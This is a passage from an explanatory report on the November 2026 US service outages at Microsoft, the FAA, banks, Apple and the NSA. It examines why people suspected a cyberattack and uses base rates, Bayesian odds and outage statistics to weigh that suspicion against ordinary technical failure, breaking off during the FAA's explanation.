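# Cyberattack fears during the November 2026 US outages, and how attacks were ruled out

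## What failed in November 2026, and why people suspected hackers

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of computer failures interrupted email, air travel, banking and other services in the United States. Microsoft's office software failed first. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted flights nationwide the next day. After the weekend, problems occurred at the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Many Americans suspected hackers, possibly using artificial intelligence (AI). The companies and federal officials blamed technical faults and said they saw no sign of a coordinated attack.

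An outage is a loss or serious slowdown of a service, whatever the cause. A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to break into, disrupt or misuse computer systems. A cyberattack can cause an outage, as when criminals lock a company out of its files until it pays, but a thief can also copy customer records while every service keeps running. Nobody disputed in November that there were outages, but people disagreed about whether attackers had caused them and whether there had been a coordinated attack, meaning one campaign by the same attacker against several targets.

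Customers could not tell for themselves whether hackers were responsible. A hacked bank and a bank with a software bug look exactly the same from a phone, according to Digitally Literate's *Attack or Outage?* (2026), an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI and digital life. If the bank's servers don't reply to a request from its app, the app shows an error or keeps loading, whether a faulty update crashed the servers, a surge of traffic overwhelmed them or an intruder shut them down. The evidence that would distinguish these causes, such as sign-in logs, records of recent changes and traces of malicious code, is inside the bank. The public therefore has to rely on what the bank says for the first hours, and often for much longer.

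### The failures, day by day

The dates come from ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and, for Microsoft, from Matthews's *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* (2026).

- **Thursday 12 November:** Microsoft 365, including the email program Outlook and the meeting program Teams, failed for many users.
- **Friday 13 November:** The FAA stopped departures across the country for about four and a half hours.
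- **Monday 16 November:** JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble reaching their accounts and making payments.
- **Monday 16 November:** United Airlines delayed about 150 flights.
- **Tuesday 17 November:** Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud stopped working for some users.
- **Tuesday 17 November:** Marriott customers had trouble signing in on its website and app.
- **Tuesday 17 November:** A classified NSA network for internal communications slowed down or failed.

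These events differed greatly in size. Matthews notes that the halt to flights was the longest nationwide one since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Microsoft outage lasted about a day and affected millions of people. At Apple, only a few thousand of its hundreds of millions of users reported problems, according to ABC News. Accounts of the NSA failure conflict. The agency described a "temporary degradation" that did not affect its most important work. Bloomberg's *Tech Paranoia Intensifies After Outages Roil Public Trust* (Stone, Gallagher and Robertson, 2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said that the network went down and that the agency asked some staff to come in late.

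People also named other services at the time, but the case for including them is weaker. Customers of Bank of America and Wells Fargo had trouble on the Monday too, but ABC News traces the delays at other large banks to the failure at Chase, so they were part of the same event. The case for Gmail is weaker still. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) mentions it, along with Apple Pay and Marriott, among the services with which users reported issues. Apple and Marriott confirmed faults of their own. For Gmail, Stanton gives only the users' reports, which show that people had trouble but not where the fault lay. A Gmail user who got no reply from an Outlook address during Microsoft's outage could easily have blamed Google.

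An attack also took place during those days. On 16 November, researchers found malicious code on the websites of 178 organisations, which had all loaded it from the marketing software company Optimizely. The attack didn't ground any flights or close any bank accounts, but it gave people who suspected hackers a confirmed case to point to.

### How the suspicion spread

People were alarmed before most of the failures had happened. Stone and colleagues report that by Sunday 15 November, when only Microsoft and the FAA had had failures, the retailer Costco had sold out of most of its expensive generators online. Shoppers bought so much long-life food, water and batteries that analysts raised their target for Costco's share price from $1,100 to $1,150. That weekend the comedy programme *Saturday Night Live* opened with a sketch about the failures, set in a meeting at the CIA.

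People suspected AI early on. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describes people online blaming an "AI agent doomsday" (an agent is an AI program that carries out tasks by itself). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on the Monday that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the outages. He was talking about faulty software, not hacking, but this was easy to miss in a television clip. When the banks had trouble too, the Fox News anchor John Roberts asked on air whether it was all coincidental "or is there something behind this?"

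On Tuesday 17 November, after Apple's services failed, the activist Laura Loomer, a prominent supporter of President Trump, wrote on X that this was "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" and that the country's leaders were lying about it. Rosciglione (2026), in *MAGA Loyalist Sends Trump Dire Warning Amid Outage Meltdown*, quotes two more of her posts, one blaming a foreign adversary and one predicting that something very bad would happen that week. Loomer also called on Trump to come home from Asia and urged Americans to keep cash. She offered no evidence. Anyone who believed her claim that leaders were lying had no reason to believe an official denial. Other viral posts blamed a foreign or extraterrestrial government.

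The post with the best-documented reach came from the FBI's Dallas office, which shared a warning about Artex, an open-source tool that uses AI models to automate intrusions. Stanton counts more than 5 million views and 12,000 reshares of the post on X. The FBI had issued the warning the week before and had not connected it to any outage, but people who saw it among posts about bank and phone outages could hardly have known that.

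Politicians from both parties and other public figures also questioned whether the outages were a coincidence. "No one who lived through COVID is believing this is all a coincidence," wrote Meghan McCain, daughter of the late Republican senator John McCain. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said a coincidence on this scale would be the greatest in the history of the world. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana told the celebrity news site TMZ that he believed hackers were behind some of the disruptions, but admitted he had no evidence of coordination. The Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, was more cautious, saying it was too early to know whether there was "some malignant activity" and that Congress needed a briefing.

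In Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, a survey of 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November, 46% believed that the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack on US infrastructure, 28% thought they were just a coincidence and 26% were not sure. By then, senior officials had denied, on television and to reporters, that there had been a coordinated attack.

The 46% is still hard to interpret. The published answers contrast a coordinated attack with coincidence, so voters who suspected one or two separate attacks, or a harmless common cause such as old equipment, had no obvious answer to choose. Rasmussen Reports also includes "over 100 websites" among the services hit, apparently a reference to the Optimizely attack, so voters who had those websites in mind were right that the list included an attack.

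In a second poll, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 US citizens between 20 and 23 November whether a cyberattack had caused the air traffic outages, whether the tech outages were related, and how worried they were about cyberattacks. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans were very or somewhat worried about major attacks on US computer systems, including 27% who were very worried. The two-thirds in the title thought major outages had become more frequent than usual.

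Whether they were right depends on the period. Downdetector, a website where users report trouble with online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. That count ends before the failures at Apple, Marriott and the NSA. But Luke Kehoe, an analyst whom Walker interviewed, said there had been three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. The month had been fairly quiet before several well-known organizations had failures within days of each other.

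### Why the suspicion was reasonable at the time

A coordinated attack would produce a cluster of failures. Joe Slowik, who directs threat research at the risk intelligence firm Dataminr, told Stone and colleagues that so many high-profile incidents so close together were unusual and concerning. But chance also produces clusters, more often than people tend to think. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that humans "generally interpret coincidences as conspiracies". That tendency explains why people suspected an attack so readily, but it doesn't show whether this cluster was a coincidence.

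Attackers also had better tools than a year or two earlier. In June the NSA and its Five Eyes partner agencies had warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. Google fixed 433 bugs in one 2026 update of its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year before. It had found 401 of them itself with the help of AI, which attackers can also use to search for flaws. Emerson Brooking, an expert on international security, says in Skinner's *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (2026) that AI allows more actors than ever to find and exploit flaws, potentially in hundreds of targets at once. All this made a large attack more plausible, but it doesn't show whether anybody had used such tools against Microsoft or the FAA.

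Iran and Russia also had possible motives for an attack. The United States had gone to war in Iran, and The Economist/YouGov asked Americans in the same November poll whether that had been the right decision. US relations with Russia were tense.

A recent attack in Europe closely resembled what people feared. Overnight on 11 October, attackers reached the systems that remotely control refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets. They pushed temperatures as high as 50°C and switched freezers into defrost mode, according to the newsletter Digitally Literate. Shops threw out spoiled stock, and some had fires. Another newsletter, The Under Report's *Your Life Has Chokepoints* (2026), says the attackers hit about 700 locations through a controller nobody had updated. It links to a French government report and says France blamed a cyber unit tied to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps,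 a branch of the Iranian armed forces, but the newsletter doesn't give the evidence. Similar attacks followed elsewhere in Europe, and on 5 November, one week before the Microsoft outage, five US federal agencies warned about attacks on industrial refrigeration.

The French case was a good reason to think that a hostile state might attack ordinary civilian life in a Western country through dull, neglected equipment. It was weaker evidence about what had happened in the United States. Freezers in hundreds of French shops had heated up on the same night, which does not happen by accident, so the damage itself pointed to an attacker. The American services mostly stopped or slowed down, which also happens when systems break without being attacked. The French attribution was public by 18 November, but people who panicked on the first weekend may not have heard of it.

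Real intrusions in the United States added to the confusion. Besides the Optimizely attack, Skinner mentions a separate cybersecurity incident involving the data of JPMorgan Chase customers. A customer who could not reach an account on Monday and then read about hackers and the same bank would naturally have connected the two.

Slow and inconsistent explanations added to the suspicion. Stone and colleagues say the lack of quick, clear answers gave conspiracy theorists an opening, and Rosciglione notes that Mullin and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave conflicting accounts of the halt to flights. Vagueness is poor evidence either way, because an organisation's first statement will be vague whether it is hiding an attack or its engineers are still looking for the fault.

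### What a denial excludes

Companies and officials answered the suspicion with denials that sound alike and differ in strength.

| Claim | What it excludes | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of an attack" | An attack whose traces investigators would already have found | An attack that nobody has detected yet | Marriott's review "found no indication" of a link to cybersecurity, in ABC News |
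| "No coordinated attack" | A single campaign behind several outages | Separate attacks on individual targets | Secretary of State Marco Rubio: "We are not under systemic attack", in Matthews |
| "Not an attack" | An attacker as the cause of the outage in question | Attacks on other targets | United's statement that its problem was not related to cybersecurity, in ABC News |

Speakers often combine these claims. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that officials had found no evidence of a coordinated cyberattack. That statement covers only what officials had found so far, and only a joint campaign. It is compatible with Senator Kennedy's view that hackers had caused some of the outages but that he had no evidence of coordination. Clayton also said, more broadly, "we are not seeing this as a cyber attack incident". That covers uncoordinated attacks as well, though it is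 still a judgement on what officials could see at the time.

News reports further blur the difference between ruling out cyberattacks and finding no evidence of them. Just below its headline, ABC News reports that officials insist the outages "were not caused by cyberattacks", but in the article's second paragraph it reports only that they insist there is no evidence that cyberattacks caused them.

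The strength of a statement that there is "no evidence" of an attack depends on who has looked, where, and for how long. An operator can truthfully make that statement ten minutes into an outage, before anyone has opened a log. Investigators rule out an attack only when they show that it was not the cause, usually by finding the fault that brought the service down and establishing that no intruder put it there.

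## Why to assume an outage first, and when to stop assuming it

Engineers may need days or weeks to rule out an attack, and customers, journalists and officials have to assume something in the meantime. Most of the technical experts who spoke to reporters in November 2026 assumed an ordinary failure until there was evidence of an attack, though they seldom stated this as a rule. The newsletter Digitally Literate came closest to doing so. It lists signs of a large attack and advises readers, until such signs appear, to "wait for the second explanation, and notice who gives it".

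An operator's engineers have usually had a chance to read the logs by the time it makes its second statement. It also matters who is speaking, because a senator or television presenter can't inspect a bank's systems the way the bank itself can.

Someone who follows this rule can still believe that attacks are common and dangerous. They assume the likelier explanation while there is little evidence, and abandon it when good evidence of an attack appears.

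### Why experts leaned towards ordinary failure

The size of a disruption is a poor guide to whether anyone intended it, because large failures can have small causes. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were "a decades-old phenomenon". She meant cascading failures, in which a small fault shifts load onto other parts of a system until they fail too. She compared them to a traffic light that stops working at a busy intersection. Cars back up, drivers turn into the surrounding streets, and soon the whole area is gridlocked, although nobody set out to block it. In an op-ed quoted by Backus (2026) in *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come*, Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who now teaches at Vanderbilt University, wrote that every failure was an accident and that each showed how a "small piece" can bring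 down a large system.

Outages are also common, and most have ordinary causes. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Mark Giles, who directs research at Ookla, which owns the outage tracker Downdetector: "A lot of these are just one-offs, maybe software problems or updates." Giles also described a cycle he had seen in banking over three or four years. A bank launches something new and spends less on resilience, and outages gradually increase. Customers complain, the bank invests in resilience, and outages fall again. He wasn't saying this had happened at Chase.

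The failures also had little in common, as both Fong-Jones and Giles remarked. Chase blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update, while the NSA's network slowed down during scheduled maintenance, according to ABC News. A single attacker would probably have left some link between the targets, such as the same malicious code or the same way in. But the lack of a visible link is fairly weak evidence against a single attacker, because the public knew only what the operators had disclosed and a capable attacker could use a different method on each target.

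These experts seem to have relied on public statements and long experience of other outages. Gioino points out that Downdetector doesn't show what caused the failures it records. International Business Times' *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (2026) describes a similar majority view, but adds that attacks may have played some part. A few people objected more strongly. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that "no one has fully explained anything", and the former CIA station chief Sean Wiswesser called it "way too presumptuous" to exclude an attack so early, in Shalev's interview *Former CIA Station Chief Says It's "Way Too Presumptuous" To Rule Out a Cyberattack* (2026). Both were objecting to people who treated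 the matter as closed, but starting from the assumption of an outage leaves it open.

### How often outages turn out to be attacks

Whether the default is sensible depends largely on the base rate, or how often outages in general turn out to be attacks. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) quotes figures from Splunk, a software company owned by Cisco. Splunk attributes 43% of downtime events to network and IT environment problems, about 30% to cybersecurity, and 24% to application or infrastructure failures. On those figures, an outage is more than twice as likely to have an ordinary technical cause as a security-related one.

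Still, 30% is high enough that people could reasonably think in November that one of the outages might be an attack.

That figure may be too high for the outages people were worried about. Splunk sells security and monitoring software, so it benefits when companies think that security incidents cause a lot of downtime. CRN doesn't explain what counts as "cybersecurity-driven", which could include a company shutting down its own servers as a precaution or security software crashing after a bad update. The figures also cover downtime events in general, many of which the public never hears about, whereas in November people suspected attacks when famous services suddenly failed.

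CRN's own list offers a rough check on famous services, and CRN attributes none of its ten entries to hackers. A cooling failure overheated an Amazon data centre in Virginia. A badly designed database index made Google's Gemini unavailable for about seven hours. Damage to an underground cable cut power in the US Virgin Islands, which stopped much of the internet traffic there. One entry describes deliberate disruption, but by government filtering in Iran and drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

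CRN gives no technical cause for three of the ten outages. Verizon, for example, said only that it saw "no indication of a cyberattack" behind an outage that led to more than 2.3 million user reports. The other seven have known causes, and none was an attack. If 30% of such outages were attacks, seven in a row without one would happen only about 8% of the time (0.7 to the seventh power), so the true share for big cloud services is probably lower. But seven is a very small sample, and CRN chose outages of cloud and internet services, so its list would not include a hospital or retailer whose files criminals had locked.

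*Cable cuts, storms, and DNS* (2026), from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, also counts more than 180 internet disruptions in 2025. For the last quarter of that year, it lists cable cuts, power failures, extreme weather, the war in Ukraine, technical problems and one government-ordered shutdown as causes. These disruptions mostly affected the connections of countries and regions. They show how many things can break the internet, but they are little help in estimating how often hackers cause a bank's app to fail.

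None of these figures is a base rate for coordinated attacks. Splunk's 30% covers any security incident at any one company. A campaign against four organisations includes at least four attacks, so such campaigns must be rarer than single attacks, and are probably far rarer. People who feared a coordinated attack in November therefore needed much stronger evidence than people who suspected that hackers had caused one of the outages.

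### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with the evidence in a particular case:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 30% chance of an attack means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there was an attack divided by its probability if there was not, so evidence against an attack has a ratio below 1.

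As an illustration, suppose a company says an internal change caused its outage, and service returns after it undoes the change. Suppose also that this is 20 times more likely without an attack than with one, a likelihood ratio of 1/20. Someone who starts from Splunk's 30%, or odds of 0.43, multiplies those odds by 1/20 and gets about 0.021, or about a 2% probability of an attack. Someone who starts from 5%, because they think Splunk's figure is much too high for this kind of outage, ends at about 0.3%.

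Microsoft had an outage of this kind in June 2026. According to CRN, the company first posted about a problem with its Copilot chat assistant on 11 June and traced it to a recent software deployment about 20 minutes later. Roughly an hour after the first post, Microsoft said it had undone the change and confirmed with affected users that the service worked again.

A successful repair doesn't rule out an attack, which is why the example uses 20 and not a million. An intruder could have made the harmful change, and undoing it would still restore the service. Goldstein warned that what a contractor had done by accident "an adversary will certainly try to do on purpose". To rule out an attack, the company has to establish who made the change and whether that person was supposed to make it.

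The table adds two other kinds of evidence, again with invented ratios.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an attack, starting from 30% | Chance of an attack, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early statement that the problem is "technical" | 1/1.5 | 22% | 3.4% |
| Undoing a named internal change restores service | 1/20 | 2% | 0.3% |
| A ransom demand that comes with internal files | 100 | 98% | 84% |

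A company's early statement that the problem is technical changes little, because the company might well say the same during an attack, before it knew better. Once the evidence is strong, the initial estimate matters much less. Someone who first put the chance of an attack at 5% and someone who put it at 30% should both think an attack likely after a credible ransom demand and very unlikely after a successful repair.

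If each of four outages had a 30% chance of being an attack, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was an attack would be 76%. With a 5% chance for each, it would still be 19%. The base rate alone therefore can't justify saying that hackers had nothing to do with any of the November failures, but evidence about each failure can. If all four operators had undone a named change and restored service, the chance of at least one attack would fall to about 8% for someone who began at 30% for each outage, and to about 1% for someone who began at 5%.

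### Whether the cluster was itself suspicious

The number of outages in one week worried people in November more than any single outage did. Judging how unusual that number was requires counting outages separately from complaints.

According to Gioino, Downdetector's seven-day total of US complaints had risen from nearly 6 million to 6.4 million by the end of Tuesday 17 November, the day Apple's services failed. That was four times the total for a typical week. Worldwide there were 14 million complaints, three times the usual number.

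Microsoft's outage accounts for most of this. It drew nearly 3.9 million US reports, more than any other outage since Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025. Chase drew about 90,000 and Apple about 81,000. (ABC News' "few thousand" Apple users may be a count at one moment, while Gioino's figure looks like a total.) Without Microsoft's outage, the week would have had about 2.5 million reports, still well above the typical 1.6 million but much less alarming.

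The number of outages was less remarkable. Downdetector calls an outage large if it receives more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day, and it records slightly more than one a week on average. It recorded four in the week to 17 November, fewer than in Christmas week or one week in June. Apple's failures raised Kehoe's 30-day count from three to four. The usual count is five, and Gioino reports that four was about normal. Giles also told her that, leaving aside the pandemic years, large outages in Downdetector's US and British data have become rarer since about 2022.

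Nield's TechRadar article *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) calls the week the worst for tech outages in 13 years. If "worst" means the number of large outages, Downdetector's data contradict this, since two other weeks in the past year alone had more. The week's biggest outage was also smaller than Amazon's in October 2025. The description could still be fair on a looser measure, such as how much people depended on the services that failed, since few weeks have included both a nationwide halt to flights and a day without Outlook.

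Downdetector's count for Tuesday 17 November fits less well with the idea of a run of separate failures. It flagged problems at 67 US services that day, the most of any day that year, compared with 16 on a typical day. Some of those services may have been working normally, because users can blame the wrong company, as may have happened with Gmail during Microsoft's outage. Many people were also nervous by that Tuesday, and probably quicker to report a slow page.

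#### How often chance produces such a week

Four large outages happened in the six days from 12 to 17 November. At the typical rate of five in 30 days, one would expect a single large outage in six days. If outages happen independently of one another and at a steady rate, their number in a given period follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting random events. With an average of one, it gives these chances for a six-day period:

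- no outages: 36.8%
- one outage: 36.8%
- two outages: 18.4%
- three outages: 6.1%
- four or more: 1.9%

The chance of about 2% applies to six days chosen in advance, but people noticed 12 to 17 November because the failures happened then. The figure therefore supports those who refused to believe in coincidence less than it seems to. The more relevant figure is the chance that a year contains such a cluster somewhere. A year has about 61 six-day periods, and the chance that none of them has four or more large outages is 0.981 to the power of 61, or 31%. The chance that at least one does is therefore 69%. The true figure is somewhat higher, because a cluster can also begin in one period and end in the next.

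So a cluster like this should happen by chance in most years, which fits Schneier's remark about coincidences and conspiracies. Fong-Jones also pointed out that no one notices when things go right, as they did at many banks and airlines on 16 November.

By the same numbers, the cluster should have increased suspicion of a coordinated attack only slightly. Chance alone produces a cluster of four in 69% of years. Even if an attack were certain to produce one, the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 0.69, or about 1.4.

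This calculation treats every large outage alike, but one of these grounded every flight in the country, which the FAA had done only once before since the attacks of 11 September 2001. A week with four large outages is ordinary, but the 69% figure doesn't apply to a week in which one of them halts all flights. The Downdetector count also doesn't include the failure of the NSA's classified network. However, many other combinations, such as a failed stock exchange and a failed mobile network, would have alarmed people just as much, and each adds to the chance that some week will be frightening.

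#### When outages are not independent

The assumption that outages are independent is doubtful, because large outages seem to cluster more than they would by chance. At the typical rate, independent outages would produce a calendar week with five or more large ones about once in three years. Downdetector recorded two such weeks in a single year, though two weeks are too few to prove much.

A shared cause would explain that. In July 2024 a faulty update to a CrowdStrike security program took down Microsoft systems around the world. It hit airlines, banks and healthcare providers at once, Fortune (2024) reported. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said that it wasn't a cyberattack and that the company had sent out a fix. Anyone who treated each failed airline and bank as a separate event would have calculated an extremely small probability of them all failing together, because they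 would have missed the shared cause. Microsoft's cloud service Azure also had trouble that day, apparently for an unrelated reason, so a shared cause and a coincidence can occur together.

Outages can also coincide because companies do the same kind of work at the same time. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes recorded 404 US network outages in October 2025 and 153 in November. Hicks, in *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage*, thinks the drop probably happened because companies did less maintenance in a month with a holiday. If that is right, outages should increase when many companies change their systems at once. Senator Mark Warner and others believed that a rush to install security patches had this effect in November 2026.

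A cluster of outages can come from one attacker hitting several targets, a bad update or a busy maintenance season, so the clustering isn't enough to identify an attack. Investigators have to look for what the failures have in common, whether a supplier, a piece of equipment or an intruder.

### A fault that could pass for an attack

People can also make the opposite mistake and see an attack in an ordinary fault. Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 would have given them plenty of reason to, because it affected the social network X, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and many other services. Some people lost access to their email, project management software and customer records at the same time, though different companies ran them. The affected sites also kept recovering and failing again, which could have looked like an attacker returning after each repair.

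Hicks explains that a small internal change caused all this. Cloudflare's Bot Management feature scores each request to a website to tell human visitors from automated programs. It relies on a configuration file that Cloudflare's servers reload every five minutes.

1. Cloudflare changed the permissions in a database.
2. Because of the change, the system began to generate files that were far too big. They listed more than 200 features, the characteristics by which Bot Management scores a request, instead of the usual 60.
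3. The bigger files exceeded a fixed limit in the software that routes traffic.
4. When a server loaded one of them, the Bot Management module crashed, and visitors got an error message.

The servers reloaded at different times. Some were still running on an old file when others had already crashed on a new one, so the websites kept going down and coming back.

Two clues pointed to the real cause. Unrelated services had failed together, which suggested a fault at a shared supplier. The website responses also lacked the components that Cloudflare uses to challenge suspected bots, which meant the module was crashing before it could handle a request.

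A wrong guess about the cause could have been harmful. Some of Cloudflare's customers redirected their traffic around the company and served visitors from their own data centres. Their sites came back but loaded more slowly, because they were running from a handful of locations instead of Cloudflare's more than 300. The sites also lost Cloudflare's filtering. This was a reasonable trade-off because the cause was a broken configuration file, but if attackers had been flooding those sites with traffic, the same step would have removed a layer of protection during the attack.

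ThousandEyes counted 91 network outages worldwide in the week of the Cloudflare outage, down from 128 the week before. Hicks argues that outages may feel more frequent because more companies now rely on the same few suppliers, so each outage affects more services.

### Signs that should overturn the default

Some signs of an attack are much stronger evidence than others. The table combines the signs Digitally Literate lists with several that usually only the operator can see. Each has an innocent explanation that investigators need to rule out before relying on it as a sign of an attack.

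| Sign | Innocent explanation to exclude |
|---|---|
| A ransom demand or a claim of responsibility | A hoaxer is taking credit for somebody else's fault |
| Stolen data | The theft was older or had nothing to do with the outage |
| Code or user accounts that nobody at the organisation recognises | A contractor or a former employee created them for legitimate work |
| Changed settings, missing money or altered records | A faulty update overwrote them |
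| Failures that return after a repair | The repair was incomplete, or the fault comes and goes, as at Cloudflare |
| Explanations that change | Engineers have learned more |
| A joint warning by federal agencies that names an attacker or a method | The agencies issued it for another reason, and the timing is a coincidence |
| The same supplier or old equipment behind several outages | The supplier made a mistake, as CrowdStrike did |
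| Failures in water, power or hospitals | These services rely on a supplier that has failed |

Unknown code, unknown accounts and altered settings are the strongest evidence of an attack, because somebody had to add or change them. They also exposed the real attacks that autumn, on the French supermarkets and through Optimizely. Neither attack began with an outage like the ones Americans feared in November. A person who watches only for outages will miss many attacks.

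Stolen data is strong evidence of a break-in but much weaker evidence that an attack caused an outage. A thief who copies customer records usually wants to go unnoticed and has little reason to crash the bank's app. To connect the JPMorgan Chase data incident that Skinner mentions with the bank's outage, investigators would need a concrete link, such as an account used both to steal the data and to make the change that caused the outage.

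Changing explanations are hard to interpret, because an honest account also changes as engineers find out more. Digitally Literate gives the examples of a "technical issue" that becomes "under investigation" and a company that discloses a breach weeks later. The rule of waiting for the second explanation works only if that explanation is better than the first. A change is more worrying when the operator withdraws a specific claim than when it adds detail to a vague one. It also matters whether the same people have changed their account. Mullin and Duffy contradicted each other about the halt to flights, but both were cabinet secretaries relaying what others had told them.

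New evidence can also change what older evidence means. Suppose the company that restored its service by undoing a named change then finds an administrator account that nobody recognises. If such an account is 50 times more likely after an attack than without one, someone who had lowered their estimate of the chance of an attack from 5% to 0.3% should raise it to about 12%. Even that is too low, because the repair was reassuring only while an employee had presumably made the faulty change, and now an intruder may have made it. The company would have to check which account made the change before counting the repair as evidence against an attack.

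Outsiders can't carry out that check, and skilled intruders try to hide unknown accounts and altered records even from the organisation itself. Finding no such signs on the first day is therefore only weak evidence against an attack. The evidence is stronger once the operator has had weeks to search and has published a report detailed enough for other engineers to find mistakes.

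## Checking the cause given for each failure

Microsoft published a post-incident report on 20 November, eight days after its email service failed. This type of report is an operator's own written account of what failed, why, and how the operator repaired it. Microsoft's report has 15 pages, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary by a consultancy that specialises in Microsoft's software. United Airlines gave far less detail, blaming its delays on a "technology issue".

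Four questions help to compare such different explanations:

1. Does the explanation name a specific fault or change? "A technical issue" fits any outage, so nobody can show it to be false. If a company names a component and a date, its staff, suppliers and customers may be able to contradict it.
2. Does that fault explain the timing and the symptoms? It should be clear why the service failed on that day, and why some parts failed and others kept working.
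3. Did undoing the fault or change restore service? If so, it was very probably part of the cause, though an intruder could still have put it there.
4. Has anyone outside the operator checked the explanation? It matters what the outsider was able to see, since users' reports can confirm an outage but not its cause.

Engineers look for the root cause, the fault or change without which the failure would not have happened. A failure can have more than one root cause, because several conditions may all have been necessary.

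### Microsoft's dormant bug

Microsoft traced its outage to a bug that it had distributed itself, months earlier. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, explained this in a social media post on 16 November, which Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, summarises. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) adds detail. Together they describe this sequence:

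1. In July, Microsoft began to roll out a software change that contained a defect. It affected a configuration of Windows used for Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook. Standard Windows did not have the defect.
2. The change ran worldwide for more than three months without causing problems.
3. By 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced the capacity available to handle traffic.
4. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams began to send its traffic through the Exchange Online gateways, the servers that receive users' requests and pass them on.
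5. When North American traffic reached its peak on Thursday, the defect made overloaded gateway servers stop responding.
6. The service automatically redirected traffic away from the failed servers. The extra load overwhelmed others, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers in a key gateway had stopped responding.

This was a cascading failure like the gridlock Fong-Jones described. An example with invented numbers shows how one can happen so suddenly. Suppose ten servers share 700 requests a second equally, and a defect limits each server to 90. With all ten running, each gets 70. If maintenance removes two, the other eight get 87.5 each, which is still within the limit. If one of those then fails, the remaining seven get 100 each, which is over the limit, so they all fail. Without the defect, each server might have handled 120, and seven would have been enough.

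Microsoft makes the same point about its own servers. It says that reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and peak demand would not together have caused a disruption without the defect. That makes the defect the root cause and the other three its triggers. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, also lists a broken containment system among the reasons the outage grew so large.

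Microsoft's explanation is specific, and parts of it are embarrassing for the company. Its test labs used a different mix of traffic and equipment from the real service. The bug was worse on newer machines with more processing cores, but the tests had focused on less powerful ones. A company inventing a harmless story to hide an attack would have little reason to add that its tests were inadequate.

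The bug also explains the timing and symptoms. The failure began at 16:20 UTC, or 11:20 a.m. in New York, when much of North America was at work. Within about an hour, users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems, as one would expect if the service was redirecting traffic from failed servers to healthy ones. Exchange Online, whose gateways contained the defect, was affected most.

An attacker would have found this bug hard to use. They would have had to plant it by July or discover it later, then wait for a day when Microsoft's maintenance and Teams traffic had left the gateways short of capacity. Attackers can also overwhelm servers by flooding them with requests, but Microsoft should be able to tell such a flood from traffic from its own Teams program.

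The recovery is weaker evidence, because we can infer less about the cause from a gradual recovery than from a quick one like Copilot's in June. According to 365Fanatic, the disruption lasted almost 24 hours, until 16:10 UTC on Friday, and Microsoft didn't declare the incident over until Saturday. Walker explains that traffic overwhelmed the servers as they were recovering, which is common in a cascade because a restarted server immediately receives all the waiting requests.

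Microsoft's account stayed consistent as it became more detailed. *Was the Microsoft 365 outage a hack?* (Parmar, 2026) reports that the company denied there were signs of a cyberattack as early as Friday morning. That denial was weak evidence because email was still failing. Two days later, Microsoft wrote in a preliminary report, "A latent defect caused servers to become overwhelmed" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The final report keeps that explanation and adds the triggers.

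Still, nearly all the evidence comes from Microsoft. Reports from Downdetector users support Microsoft's account of when the outage began and how far it spread. Business customers could use their own records of failed connections to contradict a false timeline. But neither group can inspect the gateways or the July change.

### The FAA's router in Arkansas

The trouble at the FAA began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November. It spread to 17 of the agency's 22 en route centres, which control aircraft between airports, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The agency then kept planes on the ground "out of an abundance of caution", according to its question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*. So the network failure stopped flights only indirectly, by causing officials to lose trust in the network.

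Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., but the effects lasted for three days. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers.

The explanation took more than two weeks to develop:

- **First reports:** Unnamed sources told CBS News, for *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), that a network update had led to a reboot and a crash.
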